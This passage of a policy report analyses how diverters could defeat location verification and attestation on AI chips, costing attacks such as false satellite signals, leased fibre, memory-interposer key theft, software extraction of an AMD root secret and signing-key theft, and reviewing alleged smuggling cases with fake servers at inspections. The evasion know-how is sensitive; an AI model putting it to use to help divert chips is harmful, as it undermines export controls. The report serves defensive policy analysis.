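| Random return requests | Location | High |
| Ping-based location verification | Location | High |
| Remote video inspections with fixed cameras | Location | Medium |
| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Location | Medium |
| Enhanced background checks on customers | User | Medium |
| Audits of those background checks | User | Medium |
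| Audits of the computing power that cloud companies supply | Use | Medium |
| Checks on export documents | Location | Low |
| Comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business | Use | Low |

A high rating means a method is difficult for any adversary in the range to evade. Medium means a sophisticated actor has ways around it, and low means a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it alone. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test them by experiment.

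The high rating for ping-based location verification is hard to reconcile with their own description of the method. They write that it "can be evaded" by slowing the replies, speeding them up over private fibre, or taking control of a landmark server.

Adding delay and using private fibre are weaker attacks than they sound. Delay only makes a chip look farther away, and private fibre can't beat a limit based on the speed of light. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume a chip is in a restricted country whenever it can't rule that out. A hostile landmark server is a more serious threat.

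The list leaves out extraction of the attestation key, which O'Gara and colleagues include. A state-linked entity with a good laboratory may be able to extract one. Until somebody tests the chips, "medium" would therefore be a safer rating against that adversary under Avellar and Grunewald's definitions.

A broker needs no technical skill to get round the method, because it doesn't cover chips in transit. The broker may have been paid and closed the company before anyone notices that a missing chip is sending no signal, so the method could work as designed without stopping the diversion.

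On-site inspections also earned a high rating despite a known case of alleged deception. According to the 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald cite, smugglers put manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection, neither of which requires a laboratory. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company name its representatives in advance, and that inspectors check their credentials on arrival and confirm that the machines work. The high rating makes sense only for inspections that check both the credentials and the machines.

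A single rating for each method hides differences between attackers. The same method may be strong against a cloud company that has moved some of its registered chips, weaker against a state laboratory, and too late for a broker. Avellar and Grunewald do, however, recommend combining methods, with continuous ping-based checks and inspections when something looks wrong.

### The four schemes beside RAND's grades

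The table compares the eleven kinds of attacker with OC1 to OC5. "No match" means that choosing a grade would require inventing facts about the attacker or ignoring facts the scheme gives.

| Scheme | Attacker | Nearest RAND grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS and IAPS | Minimally adversarial | OC1 or OC2 | RAND grades the operation, so a rich company that spends little on an attack ranks low |
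| CNAS and IAPS | Covertly adversarial | **No match** | "Substantial" spending could mean anything from OC3 to OC5 |
| CNAS and IAPS | Openly adversarial | OC4 or OC5 | Fits states, but RAND does not record openness |
| Petrie | Covert $1 billion project | **No match** | OC5's budget without a state's powers |
| Petrie | State acting openly | OC5 | Fits on skill, tools and access, but RAND does not record openness |
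| Ansari | Commercial actors | **No match** | Could be one employee or a large engineering team |
| Ansari | Well-resourced non-state actors | **No match** | Perhaps OC3 by means, but a permissive jurisdiction gives them some of the legal cover that RAND reserves for OC4 and OC5 |
| Ansari | States with laboratories | OC4 or OC5 | Depends on how high a priority the state gives the operation |
| Avellar and Grunewald | State-linked entities | **No match** | A link to a state may bring its specialists, its money, or only its tolerance |
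| Avellar and Grunewald | Commercial actors using intermediaries | **No match** | The category describes how they buy chips and leaves out their skill and budget |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Brokers | **No match** | May have OC1's technical skill and handle millions of dollars' worth of chips |

Only four of the eleven have a reasonable match, and three of those are states or mostly states. RAND's scale works best for chips when the attacker is the kind of organisation RAND had in mind, a government with a large technical staff. It works worst for companies and middlemen, who differ from one another in ways the grades don't measure.

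The four schemes also classify the same attacker differently. A shell company is covertly adversarial in the IAPS table, probably tier 1 in Ansari's scheme, and either a buyer's tool or a broker in Avellar and Grunewald's. Both of Petrie's attackers are far more capable than a shell company. A regulator who took a required protection from one scheme and an attacker from another could easily end up with a chip designed to stop the wrong attacker.

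### Willingness to be discovered

The CNAS settings include how much an attacker minds being caught, a factor that is missing from RAND's definitions of OC1 to OC5.

RAND accounts for willingness in its feasibility scores, as the low score for military takeover shows, but for each score it assumes that all attackers in a grade are equally willing. Two attackers with the same means therefore get the same score even if one of them doesn't care about being caught.

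For chips, that difference can decide whether a defence works. Suppose a diverter would gain G by cheating and keep the gain even if caught, but would then suffer a loss of L. If the diverter weighs only money, the lowest chance of detection that would deter them is:

**p = G / L**

In an invented example, two companies could each gain $10 million by diverting 1,000 chips. They have the same staff, tools and budget for the job. One is an established cloud company that would lose $500 million in business if caught, and the other is a shell company with $100,000 in its account.

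| | Gain | Loss if caught | Chance of detection that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | $10 million | $500 million | 2% |
| Shell company | $10 million | $100,000 | None |

A 2% risk of detection is enough to deter the cloud company. For the shell company, the formula gives a required risk of 10,000%, so even certain detection would not deter it. RAND would put both operations in the same grade. A verifier could rely on occasional checks for the cloud company, but would have to stop the shell company before it shipped the chips, or make the chips useless afterwards.

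CNAS does record this quality, but ties it to spending. Its attackers become more open as they spend more, with the result that one of the four possible combinations is missing:

| | Fears discovery | Does not mind discovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Spends little** | Minimally adversarial, such as a US company bending a reporting rule | **Missing**, such as a shell company with one shipment to make |
| **Spends heavily** | Covertly adversarial, such as Petrie's $1 billion project | Openly adversarial, such as a state unlocking smuggled chips |

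The missing combination, low spending and no fear of punishment, matters for diversion because it is easy to achieve. Forming a company costs little, and its owners can abandon it. A small workshop in a country that tolerates smuggling also fits. Such attackers may not be able to defeat a well-protected chip, but the threat of punishment, which IAPS relies on to deter other attackers who spend little, does not deter them.

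IAPS classes shell companies as covert adversaries, which is right for part of the operation. The owners need secrecy until the chips have left the country and the buyer has paid. After that, discovery does them little harm. An attacker's fear of discovery can therefore change within weeks, while its skill and budget stay the same.

It can also depend on the rules that apply to the attacker. Ansari wants attacks by states to leave evidence, by analogy with nuclear inspections, whereas IAPS thinks an openly adversarial state calls for provable security. The two recommendations conflict only if all states behave alike. A government that has signed an AI treaty has something to lose if inspectors find a damaged chip, but one that never agreed to US export controls may not care about being caught and may not let the inspectors in.

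"Discovery" can also mean noticing an attack, identifying the attacker, or learning the method. O'Gara and colleagues mention attacks that flood landmark servers with traffic until they stop responding. Everyone would notice such an attack but might never learn who was responsible. A state that openly runs smuggled chips might still hide how it unlocked them, so that the maker can't fix the weakness in the next generation. The CNAS definitions don't separate these cases, even though an "openly adversarial" attacker may still want to keep its method secret.

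## What do attacks on a chip in hand cost, and who can afford them?

Researchers have faked satellite positions and extracted secret keys from server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000, RAND's budget limit for OC1. None of the attacks described below extracted an attestation key from an AI chip, and there is much less public evidence about doing so.

The prices cover equipment or services, but not the researchers' wages, which are probably the larger cost, or the chip itself, which a diverter already has.

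### False location signals

Satellite and network positioning are the cheapest to fool. The $200 estimate for satellite positioning comes from a 2018 attack that IAPS cites. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used false satellite signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course, and its instruments showed nothing wrong.

Network positioning locates a device using nearby wifi networks, phone masts or its internet address. One researcher faked such a position for less than $120.

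Neither attack requires much skill or opening the chip, and both fit an OC1 budget. One transmitter could probably mislead every satellite receiver in a room, so the cost per chip in a data centre would be close to zero. Receivers that are harder to mislead usually need extra antennas or motion sensors, which are unlikely to fit on an AI chip. Only armed forces are allowed to use the encrypted satellite signals.

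These attacks don't affect ping-based location verification, which uses neither kind of signal, but they matter for tools that combine several clues. The more weight such a tool gives to internet addresses, the closer the price of fooling it comes to $120.

### Interference with timing and trusted servers

Even an OC5 operation can't make a chip look nearer to the trusted server than the speed of light allows, as long as the key is still in the chip and the server is honest.

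Chips that have not been diverted often fail a test based on that limit. IAPS applied the strictest version, which assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, to real network delays and estimated that it might fail to clear such chips more than half the time. Internet routes can be very indirect. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

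A verifier with that many false alarms will be tempted to estimate distance from typical internet speeds, which would let a diverter use private fibre to make a chip seem closer than it is. If the verifier assumes that traffic covers 100 km per millisecond, a chip 2,000 km away on a straight private fibre could answer in 10 ms one way and seem to be only 1,000 km away. If the verifier instead used the physical limit of 200 km per millisecond, it would correctly place the chip 2,000 km away.

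IAPS estimates that leasing one strand of fibre costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. At that rate, a link from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost about $94,000 to $1.4 million a year. The low end fits an OC3 budget and the high end needs OC4. But one strand can carry the replies of every chip at the site, so at a site with 10,000 chips the lease costs $9 to $140 per chip per year. A company that already leases fibre would pay almost nothing extra.

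Adding delay is cheaper still. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 where added delays shifted a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. This works against a system that estimates a position, but not against one that refuses to clear any chip with a slow reply.

Taking over the trusted servers is a more powerful attack. In 2021 work cited by IAPS, an attacker who controlled a third of the servers could shift the estimated position by about 700 km. In a network of 100 to 500 servers, a third would be roughly 33 to 167. Fewer might be enough if the verifier accepts a fast reply to any single server as proof that a chip is nearby, because one compromised server could then falsely report a fast reply from every chip. Requiring several servers to agree would make this harder.

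IAPS gives no price for a takeover. RAND's original scale fits this attack well because the diverter has to break into computers that someone else is guarding.

### Cheap attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing hides data from the machine's operator and relies on attestation keys to prove that this protection is on. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that used a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard.

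| Attack | Processors affected | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Battering RAM** | Servers with the older DDR4 memory, including Intel's third-generation Xeon | Under $50 | Sensitive data from protected memory |
| **WireTap** | Intel's third-generation Xeon | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| **TEE.fail** | Servers with the newer DDR5 memory, including Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 and AMD's Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and other signing keys from a protected AMD system |

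KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind the Battering RAM attack, says the attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the WireTap team at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used second-hand electronics that anyone can buy.

Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues call that figure a vast overestimate. They built their own device for less than $1,000 with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and outdated test equipment, and they think a hobbyist could do the same.

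On RAND's scale, the budget for this kind of attack therefore fell from OC3 to OC1. In ENISA's scheme, the equipment went from specialised to standard. The price fell because someone tried cheaper tools, so a grade based on published prices may last only until someone finds even cheaper ones.

Owning the server also makes the attack easier, because the attacker must control the operating system and an owner already does. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, describes a version of the TEE.fail device small enough to smuggle into a data centre in a briefcase, but an owner can use a bigger one. The attack takes about three minutes, after which the attacker can remove the device.

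Chuang and colleagues took their keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. An attacker can use a stolen key to sign false statements on any computer, including one with another company's processor. One key is enough if the verifier accepts any genuine Intel key. If the verifier requires a different key from every server, the attacker has to visit each one. At three minutes per server, 10,000 servers would take one device about 500 hours.

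### What TEE.fail means for Nvidia's chips

Without extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU, the TEE.fail team presented a genuine attestation report from a GPU in another computer as their own, then ran their work with no protection. Goodin explains that Nvidia's reports don't tie the GPU to the protected system that uses it. Nvidia's attestation feature is available on the H100, H200, B100 and B200.

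If a location system checked only that a genuine Nvidia GPU was answering, one GPU in Singapore could answer for thousands in Shenzhen. A system that requires each chip to sign with its own key would prevent this, because the GPU in Singapore would sign with the wrong key and a reply relayed from the right GPU in Shenzhen would arrive too late.

An attacker also can't simply move the memory device from a server processor to an AI chip. Server memory sits in slots, where an attacker can insert a device. The main memory of Nvidia's data centre GPUs is in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to probe it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's confidential computing, lists such probing among the attacks Nvidia doesn't try to stop. The packaging makes the attack harder, but nobody has shown that it keeps the key safe.

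### How the makers replied

None of the three chip makers disputed the TEE.fail results in their replies:

- **Intel** treats such attacks as out of scope. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, the new research doesn't change that. A spokesman told Goodin that full protection would add significantly to the cost of owning the machines.
- **AMD** said that attacks on the memory connection of a running machine fall outside its published threat model, and that data centres have other layers of security.
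- **Nvidia** said that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to its GPUs.

These answers are reasonable for a customer who rents computers in a well-guarded data centre, but they don't help a verifier who is checking on the data centre's owner. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's system, points out that one company usually both houses the hardware and runs the software. Under AMD's model, that company is trusted to house the hardware but not to run the software. If the company is diverting chips, the model depends on trusting the party the verifier needs to check.

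Marketing sometimes overstates how well chips resist physical attacks. Goodin found that Nvidia had advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". A regulator who relied on that claim would badly overestimate what the chips can withstand.

Updates offer limited protection against these attacks. AMD and Intel issued fixes for BadRAM, an earlier memory attack that the Leuven team and others published in 2024, but Battering RAM bypassed them in 2025. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't fix the memory encryption in its current processors with an update, and they expect this type of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

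Some users have responded by checking where their servers are and accepting only machines in trusted data centres. For chip diversion, this would be circular, because location verification itself depends on the attestation key staying secret. There must first be independent evidence that the key is secret, such as a trusted cloud company vouching for the machine.

### A root secret extracted by software alone

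Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, a server processor, using only software. In 2021, another team obtained the same kind of secret, but had to open the machine and disturb the processor's power supply.

The root secret matters because AMD derives a different attestation key from it for each version of the chip's security firmware. In simplified form, for version v, numbered from 0 to 255:

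**K(v) = the root secret, hashed 255 − v times**

A hash is a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. Someone who breaks version 10 can hash its value to get the values for versions 9, 8 and so on, but can't calculate the one for version 11. AMD can therefore fix a flaw, raise the version number and let verifiers require the new key. But an attacker with the root secret can calculate the key for every version, including future ones, so no update restores trust in that chip.

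The attacker needs full control of the server's software and the ability to replace its firmware, and an owner has both. The secret is different in every chip, so the attacker has to repeat the attack on each one. One version requires 256 restarts, which would take about 21 hours per chip, assuming five minutes per restart. The owner could probably automate the work and run it on every server at once, in which case ten thousand chips might take about as long as one.

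Shen and Qin have published the code for the complete attack. Someone who already owns a suitable server could repeat it on an OC1 budget, though developing it took much more skill. AMD had listed the flaw they started from in a 2021 security bulletin with almost no technical detail, so they had to work out what it was and how to use it.

Shen and Qin's result points to a limit of unique keys. A separate key in every chip makes laboratory attacks expensive to repeat, but it protects much less against an attack that runs as a program. EPYC Milan is not an AI chip, however, and Shen and Qin did not show that Nvidia's GPUs have a similar flaw.

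### Laboratory work on the silicon

Harrison and colleagues separate attacks on the circuit board from attacks on the silicon. They count disturbing a chip's power supply and measuring its emissions as board-level attacks, because the attacker leaves the silicon untouched. Attacks on the silicon probe or change the chip's own circuits.

Attacking the chip itself is harder than attacking the board, partly because the attacker has much more to understand. A board has tens to thousands of components, while a chip may have more than a billion transistors, and the attacker has to find the few that matter.

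Skilled university researchers can sometimes do such work on simpler products. In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov reached a live, battery-powered chip inside a Vasco login device, despite protective wires set in epoxy. *Tamper Resistance* attributes this to "decent lab technique".

None of these works gives a price or a time for extracting a key from a current AI chip. The rental price of a focused ion beam workstation, about $100 an hour, allows a rough illustration. If one key took an invented 40 hours of machine time:

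| | One chip | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine time** | 40 hours | 400,000 hours |
| **Rental cost** | $4,000 | $40 million |
| **Machines needed to finish in a year, running nonstop** | 1 | 46 |
| **Lowest grade whose budget covers it** | OC2 | OC5 |

The real figures for an AI chip are probably higher. Petrie notes that AI chips use manufacturing processes below about 7 nanometres, with features too small for most common ion beam tools to resolve. The machine that rents for $100 an hour may therefore be unable to edit the chip, in which case the attacker would need finer equipment that fewer laboratories have.

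That limit applies to editing circuits. Reading a stored key may require different tools, so the limit doesn't prove that the key is safe. Smaller transistors also don't protect against attacks through software or the circuit board.

### Signing keys and the supply chain

A diverter could also attack the people and machines that certify the chips. A maker uses a root key to certify the separate attestation key in each chip. Anyone able to sign with the root key could certify a key of their own as belonging to a genuine chip. The maker's signature on that key would be valid, but a verifier could still detect the fraud by checking the key against a register of the keys in every chip sold.

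Petrie's proposed off-switch would add another target, the key that signs permission for chips to run. A thief could use it to issue unlimited permissions and bypass the circuits in the chips. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to approve each signature and using a different key for each batch of chips. If a million chips were divided into 20 batches, one stolen key would still unlock 50,000 of them. Keeping that figure below 10,000, the number Petrie's design aims to protect, would take more than 100 batches.

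Petrie would keep these signing keys in hardware security modules, which are much better protected than an ordinary server but have also had failures. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a flaw in a Gemalto module by testing a simulated copy that came with its development software, which let them practise without risking a device or alerting anyone. They then confirmed the flaw on a real module and wrote code that could download all its secrets.

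People can be an easier target than the module. The Walker family sold US Navy key material to the Russians for more than 20 years. In another case from *Tamper Resistance*, a dishonest engineer got staff to enter master keys on a laptop that recorded them. The equipment cost no more than a laptop, but the engineer needed the staff's trust. RAND would count such an insider as OC3 because of that access, regardless of budget.

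Tampering during manufacture has no published price either. Petrie recommends taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes. If somebody had altered 1% of the chips, a random sample of 100 would include at least one altered chip with this probability:

**1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63**

If the change affected the whole production run, every sample would contain it, but the inspectors would still have to recognise it.

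### Does cost follow RAND's order?

| Attack | Cost | Repeated for each chip? | Lowest grade by budget | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False satellite or network position** | Under $120 to about $200 | Probably not | OC1 | Works only if the verifier uses these signals |
| **Private fibre** | $94,000 to $1.4 million a year in the Gdansk example | No | OC3 or OC4 | Works only if the verifier relies on typical internet speeds |
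| **Control of trusted servers** | No published price | No | Unknown | Breaking in, or help from the local state |
| **Memory attacks on server processors** | Under $50 to under $1,000 | Depends on the verifier | OC1 | Not shown to extract keys from AI chips |
| **Software attack on EPYC Milan** | Little beyond the server | Yes, but in parallel | OC1, using the published code | Shown on one generation of AMD processor |
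| **Laboratory work on silicon** | $4,000 per chip in the invented example | Yes | OC2 for one chip, OC5 for 10,000 | Specialists, and tools fine enough for the chip |
| **Theft of a signing key** | No published price | No | Unknown | An insider, or a flaw in the key's protection |

An attack's cost doesn't follow the order of the grades, and it is a poor guide to how much the attack achieves. A year of private fibre can cost more than a thousand times as much as the TEE.fail equipment, yet in the example above it only makes a chip look half as far away as it is. The TEE.fail equipment produced keys that Intel's system accepted as genuine.

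The low prices are also misleading in one respect, because they leave out the labour. TEE.fail has six authors. If each had spent half a year on it at $150,000 a year, the work would have cost:

**6 × 0.5 × $150,000 = $450,000**

That is an OC3 budget, although the parts for the attack fit an OC1 budget. RAND's order is therefore more accurate for finding an attack than for repeating one. Even a person who copies TEE.fail has to solder small parts and modify an operating system, which is probably beyond the "limited professional expertise" RAND allows at OC1. OC2 is a more realistic grade for someone who copies the attack, and OC3 for its inventors.

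Ranking attackers by capacity is most useful for laboratory attacks on many chips. Extracting one key from the silicon may take only a few thousand dollars and a contact in the right laboratory, but extracting 10,000 keys takes a building full of machines and people to run them, which few organisations below OC5 could afford.

### When AI does the expert's work

RAND's grades and ENISA's points both count expertise and time, which assumes that an expert-month produces roughly as much progress one year as the next. If AI does much of the work, a small group can carry out an attack that used to require a large one. An unchanged chip that withstood OC2 operations when it was certified might then fail against them a few years later.

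Software attacks already show signs of this. Sperisen and colleagues found that, by April 2026, better AI had made many more people capable of carrying them out.

For chips, being able to exploit known flaws may matter as much as being able to find new ones. Shen and Qin began with a flaw that AMD had announced more than four years earlier, and much of their work went into turning a vague description into a reliable attack. An AI model that is good at that work would make old security bulletins much more useful to diverters.

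AI would reduce the one-time cost of an attack much more than the per-chip cost. In the earlier hypothetical example, attack A ($1 million once, then $200 per chip) became cheaper than attack B ($50,000 once, then $20,000 per chip) above 48 chips. If AI cut both development costs by 90%, the two would cost the same at:

**n = (100,000 − 5,000) / (20,000 − 200) ≈ 5**

A diverter with only a handful of chips would then have reason to develop an attack that also works on thousands. AI therefore helps most with the attacks that matter most for large-scale diversion.

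Physical attacks should change more slowly, though there is little direct evidence. AI can help a diverter plan an experiment, study a circuit or analyse measurements, but somebody still has to get the equipment, prepare the chip and wait for the machine. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 hours of analysis and 200 hours in the laboratory. If AI made the analysis ten times faster, the total would fall from 1,200 hours to:

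**1,000 / 10 + 200 = 300 hours**

The whole project would be four times faster, not ten. Even if the analysis were instant, the 200 hours of laboratory work would remain. If each further chip needed three days on a workbench, faster analysis would barely shorten that time.

AI could also weaken physical protection by finding a way around it that doesn't involve touching the hardware. Extracting the secret in EPYC Milan required physical access in 2021 but only software in 2026. A grade based on the cost of laboratory work would not have reflected that change.

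Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws, but timing matters more for them. The first code that runs in a processor like EPYC Milan is fixed at the factory, so the maker has to find and correct a flaw in it before production to keep the flaw out of the chips it sells. A flaw that a diverter finds a year after the chips went on sale will stay in every chip already sold.

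## What capacities have known diverters shown?

Known diverters have handled billions of dollars' worth of chips and deceived trained inspectors. But as far as prosecutors and reporters have revealed, none of the people in the cases below extracted an attestation key or otherwise attacked a chip's security.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a press release, describes them as follows:

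- **Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw** was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of a US server manufacturer.
- **Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang** was a general manager in its Taiwan office.
- **Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun** was an outside broker and "fixer".

The indictment doesn't name the manufacturer, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The details below are allegations, and only Sun has admitted taking part.

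Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023 and worked like this:

1. Liaw and Chang told executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use.
2. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the US, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1.
3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, where other brokers had customers waiting.

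Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

As the orders increased, the manufacturer's compliance team grew suspicious, put shipments on hold and started audits. According to Nonproarchive's reading of the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang helped control what auditors could see and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. False leases made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying.

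The group also staged thousands of non-working replica servers where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones. They used some of the replicas for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 and again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the second visit, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. One of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection, as Avellar and Grunewald recount.

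On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left Super Micro's board, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The company is not a defendant, and said in August that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, so no jury has yet weighed the evidence against him (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

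### Which OC grade fits the scheme?

RAND's scale gives a different answer for almost every quality it measures.

| Quality | What prosecutors allege | Grade it points to |
|---|---|---|
| **Money** | $2.5 billion in purchases, plus the cost of the deception | Above OC5 for the purchases, perhaps OC3 or OC4 for the deception |
| **People** | Three defendants, other brokers and executives at Company-1 | OC3 or OC4 |
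| **Duration** | About October 2023 to at least December 2025 | OC5 |
| **Technical skill** | Replica servers and moved stickers | OC1 at most |
| **Inside access** | A co-founder and a general manager | OC3 |
| **State help** | None alleged | OC3 or below |

The money is the hardest to grade. RAND's budget column covers what attackers spend on an operation, and $2.5 billion is two and a half times the OC5 limit. But nearly all of it bought goods that the group could sell again. The deception was much cheaper. If the group had 3,000 replicas at an invented price of $500 each, they would have cost:

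**3,000 × $500 = $1.5 million**

That is slightly above the OC3 limit. The same scheme's budget could therefore be OC4 or off the scale, depending on whether the chips count as an expense or as stock.

OC3 is probably the best fit, because it covers disloyal employees, and the manufacturer needed SL3's programme against insider threats. But RAND's insider has little money and has to get past the organisation's controls, whereas Liaw, if the allegations are true, was senior enough to get them relaxed.

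The grade would also mislead a chip designer. A designer asked to stop OC3 would strengthen the chip against experienced security professionals, which would not have stopped people who never tried to break into a chip. Checking that the servers worked would have been more useful. Diverters can use a hair dryer to move a serial number label, but they can't move an attestation key that way. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors could verify the identity of a powered-on chip.

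### Three contrasting cases

Diverters can get enough cover from an ordinary business, without a senior insider. AI Frontiers describes a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

Some suspected diverters also run real data centres. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but nobody has proved this, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none did. A company like this could show inspectors working servers, whereas Company-1 used replicas.

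Some buyers at the other end of the trade have their own technical staff. C4ADS (2026), a US research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips came through companies without the proper credentials, as part of larger contracts. Most of these institutions have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

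| | Pharmaceutical company | Megaspeed (unproven) | Chinese universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | $300 million in chips | At least $4.6 billion in imports | $1.7 million in chips |
| **People** | One company and its partners | One cloud company | Several institutions and their suppliers |
| **Duration** | Six months | Up to about two years | About seven months |
| **Technical skill** | None reported | Runs large data centres | Probably substantial, but no attack reported |
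| **Inside access** | None reported | A large customer's relationship with Nvidia | None reported |
| **State help** | None reported | None reported | Most buyers have state ties |
| **OC grade** | OC1 by skill, OC5 by money | No sensible match | OC1 by method, OC4 by money |

Diverters don't need large sums of money either. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four US residents in a case that Epoch AI lists at 400 chips. One student on Epoch AI's list moved six chips. The student is easy to grade on RAND's scale, as OC1, but the scale becomes less useful as the number of chips grows, because a diverter can expand by buying and selling more without learning anything about hardware.

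### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Tavenner's figure of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 appears to come from Epoch AI. Its median estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways:

- **Diversion.** The researchers listed public allegations covering about 157,000 chips. They reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then increased it to account for undetected schemes.
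- **Resale.** They multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, they assumed 38 to 150 sellers, most handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They then increased the result to include chips that never pass through such sellers.

Because these inputs are all uncertain, they ran simulations that drew random values for each one, then combined the two sets of results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate.

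The detection rate matters most. Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of diverted computing power, with a range of 10% to 80%. It also assumes that public reports are about 80% accurate. A simplified version of the diversion estimate is then:

**157,000 × 0.8 / 0.25 ≈ 502,000 chips**

The estimate rises to about 1.3 million if the detection rate is 10% and falls to 157,000 if it is 80%. The assumed rate is based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured it for chips.

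Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS researchers estimated about 136,000 chips for 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk built on their work to estimate 216,000 for 2025. Epoch AI borrowed parts of the CNAS method for its resale estimate. The CNAS and ChinaTalk figures are sometimes combined into a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many Nvidia H100s. This total doesn't confirm Epoch AI's figure, which is in a different unit. In H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power.

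The known cases are very uneven in size. Epoch AI attributes about 80,000 chips to the Super Micro case and up to 50,000 to Megaspeed. Together they would make up this share of the chips in its list:

**(80,000 + 50,000) / 157,000 ≈ 83%**

A policy that aims to reduce total diversion should therefore concentrate on a few large operations. Small operations may still divert a significant number of chips together. Reporters in 2024 found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips in China, many with only dozens to sell each month.

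### Why the known cases may mislead

Only detected schemes are visible, and the people who get caught may be less capable than those who don't. Suppose there are 100 schemes, of which 90 rely on false paperwork and ten on technical attacks. If investigators detect 30% of the paperwork schemes but only 3% of the technical ones, they will find about 27 paperwork schemes. The chance that they find no technical scheme at all is:

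**0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74**

They could easily conclude that technical attacks don't happen, although one scheme in ten would involve them.

On the other hand, the known cases may overstate how much money and how many people a typical diverter has. Large schemes attract attention, and sellers who advertise are easier for journalists to find than companies that quietly arrange their own imports. One $120 million order was so big that it triggered an inspection by Nvidia.

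The other limit is that diverters have had little reason to attack chips. No law required location verification during any of these schemes, and Nvidia had not yet announced its own requirement. A smuggled chip worked in Shenzhen without any proof that it was in Singapore, so a diverter would have wasted money by paying a laboratory to extract its attestation key.

The absence of attacks on AI chips so far is weak evidence about what diverters would do once their business depended on faking a chip's location. Smartcards also had few serious attackers until pay television gave people a reason to attack them.

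Many could afford to do more. Epoch AI lists one deal for about 2,000 chips that cost roughly $50 million at the manufacturer's price and $103 million on resale. Before freight, commissions and other costs, the margin per chip was:

**($103 million − $50 million) / 2,000 = $26,500**

For 2,000 chips, the earlier hypothetical attack A ($1 million once, then $200 per chip) would cost $1.4 million, less than 3% of that margin. Attack B ($50,000 once, then $20,000 per chip) would cost about $40 million and still leave some profit.

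Another deal on the list, for 4,800 chips, had a margin of only about $10,400 per chip. At that margin, diverters could still afford attack A, but attack B would turn the profit into a loss. If location verification made smuggled chips scarcer, margins might rise, which would give diverters more to spend on attacks.

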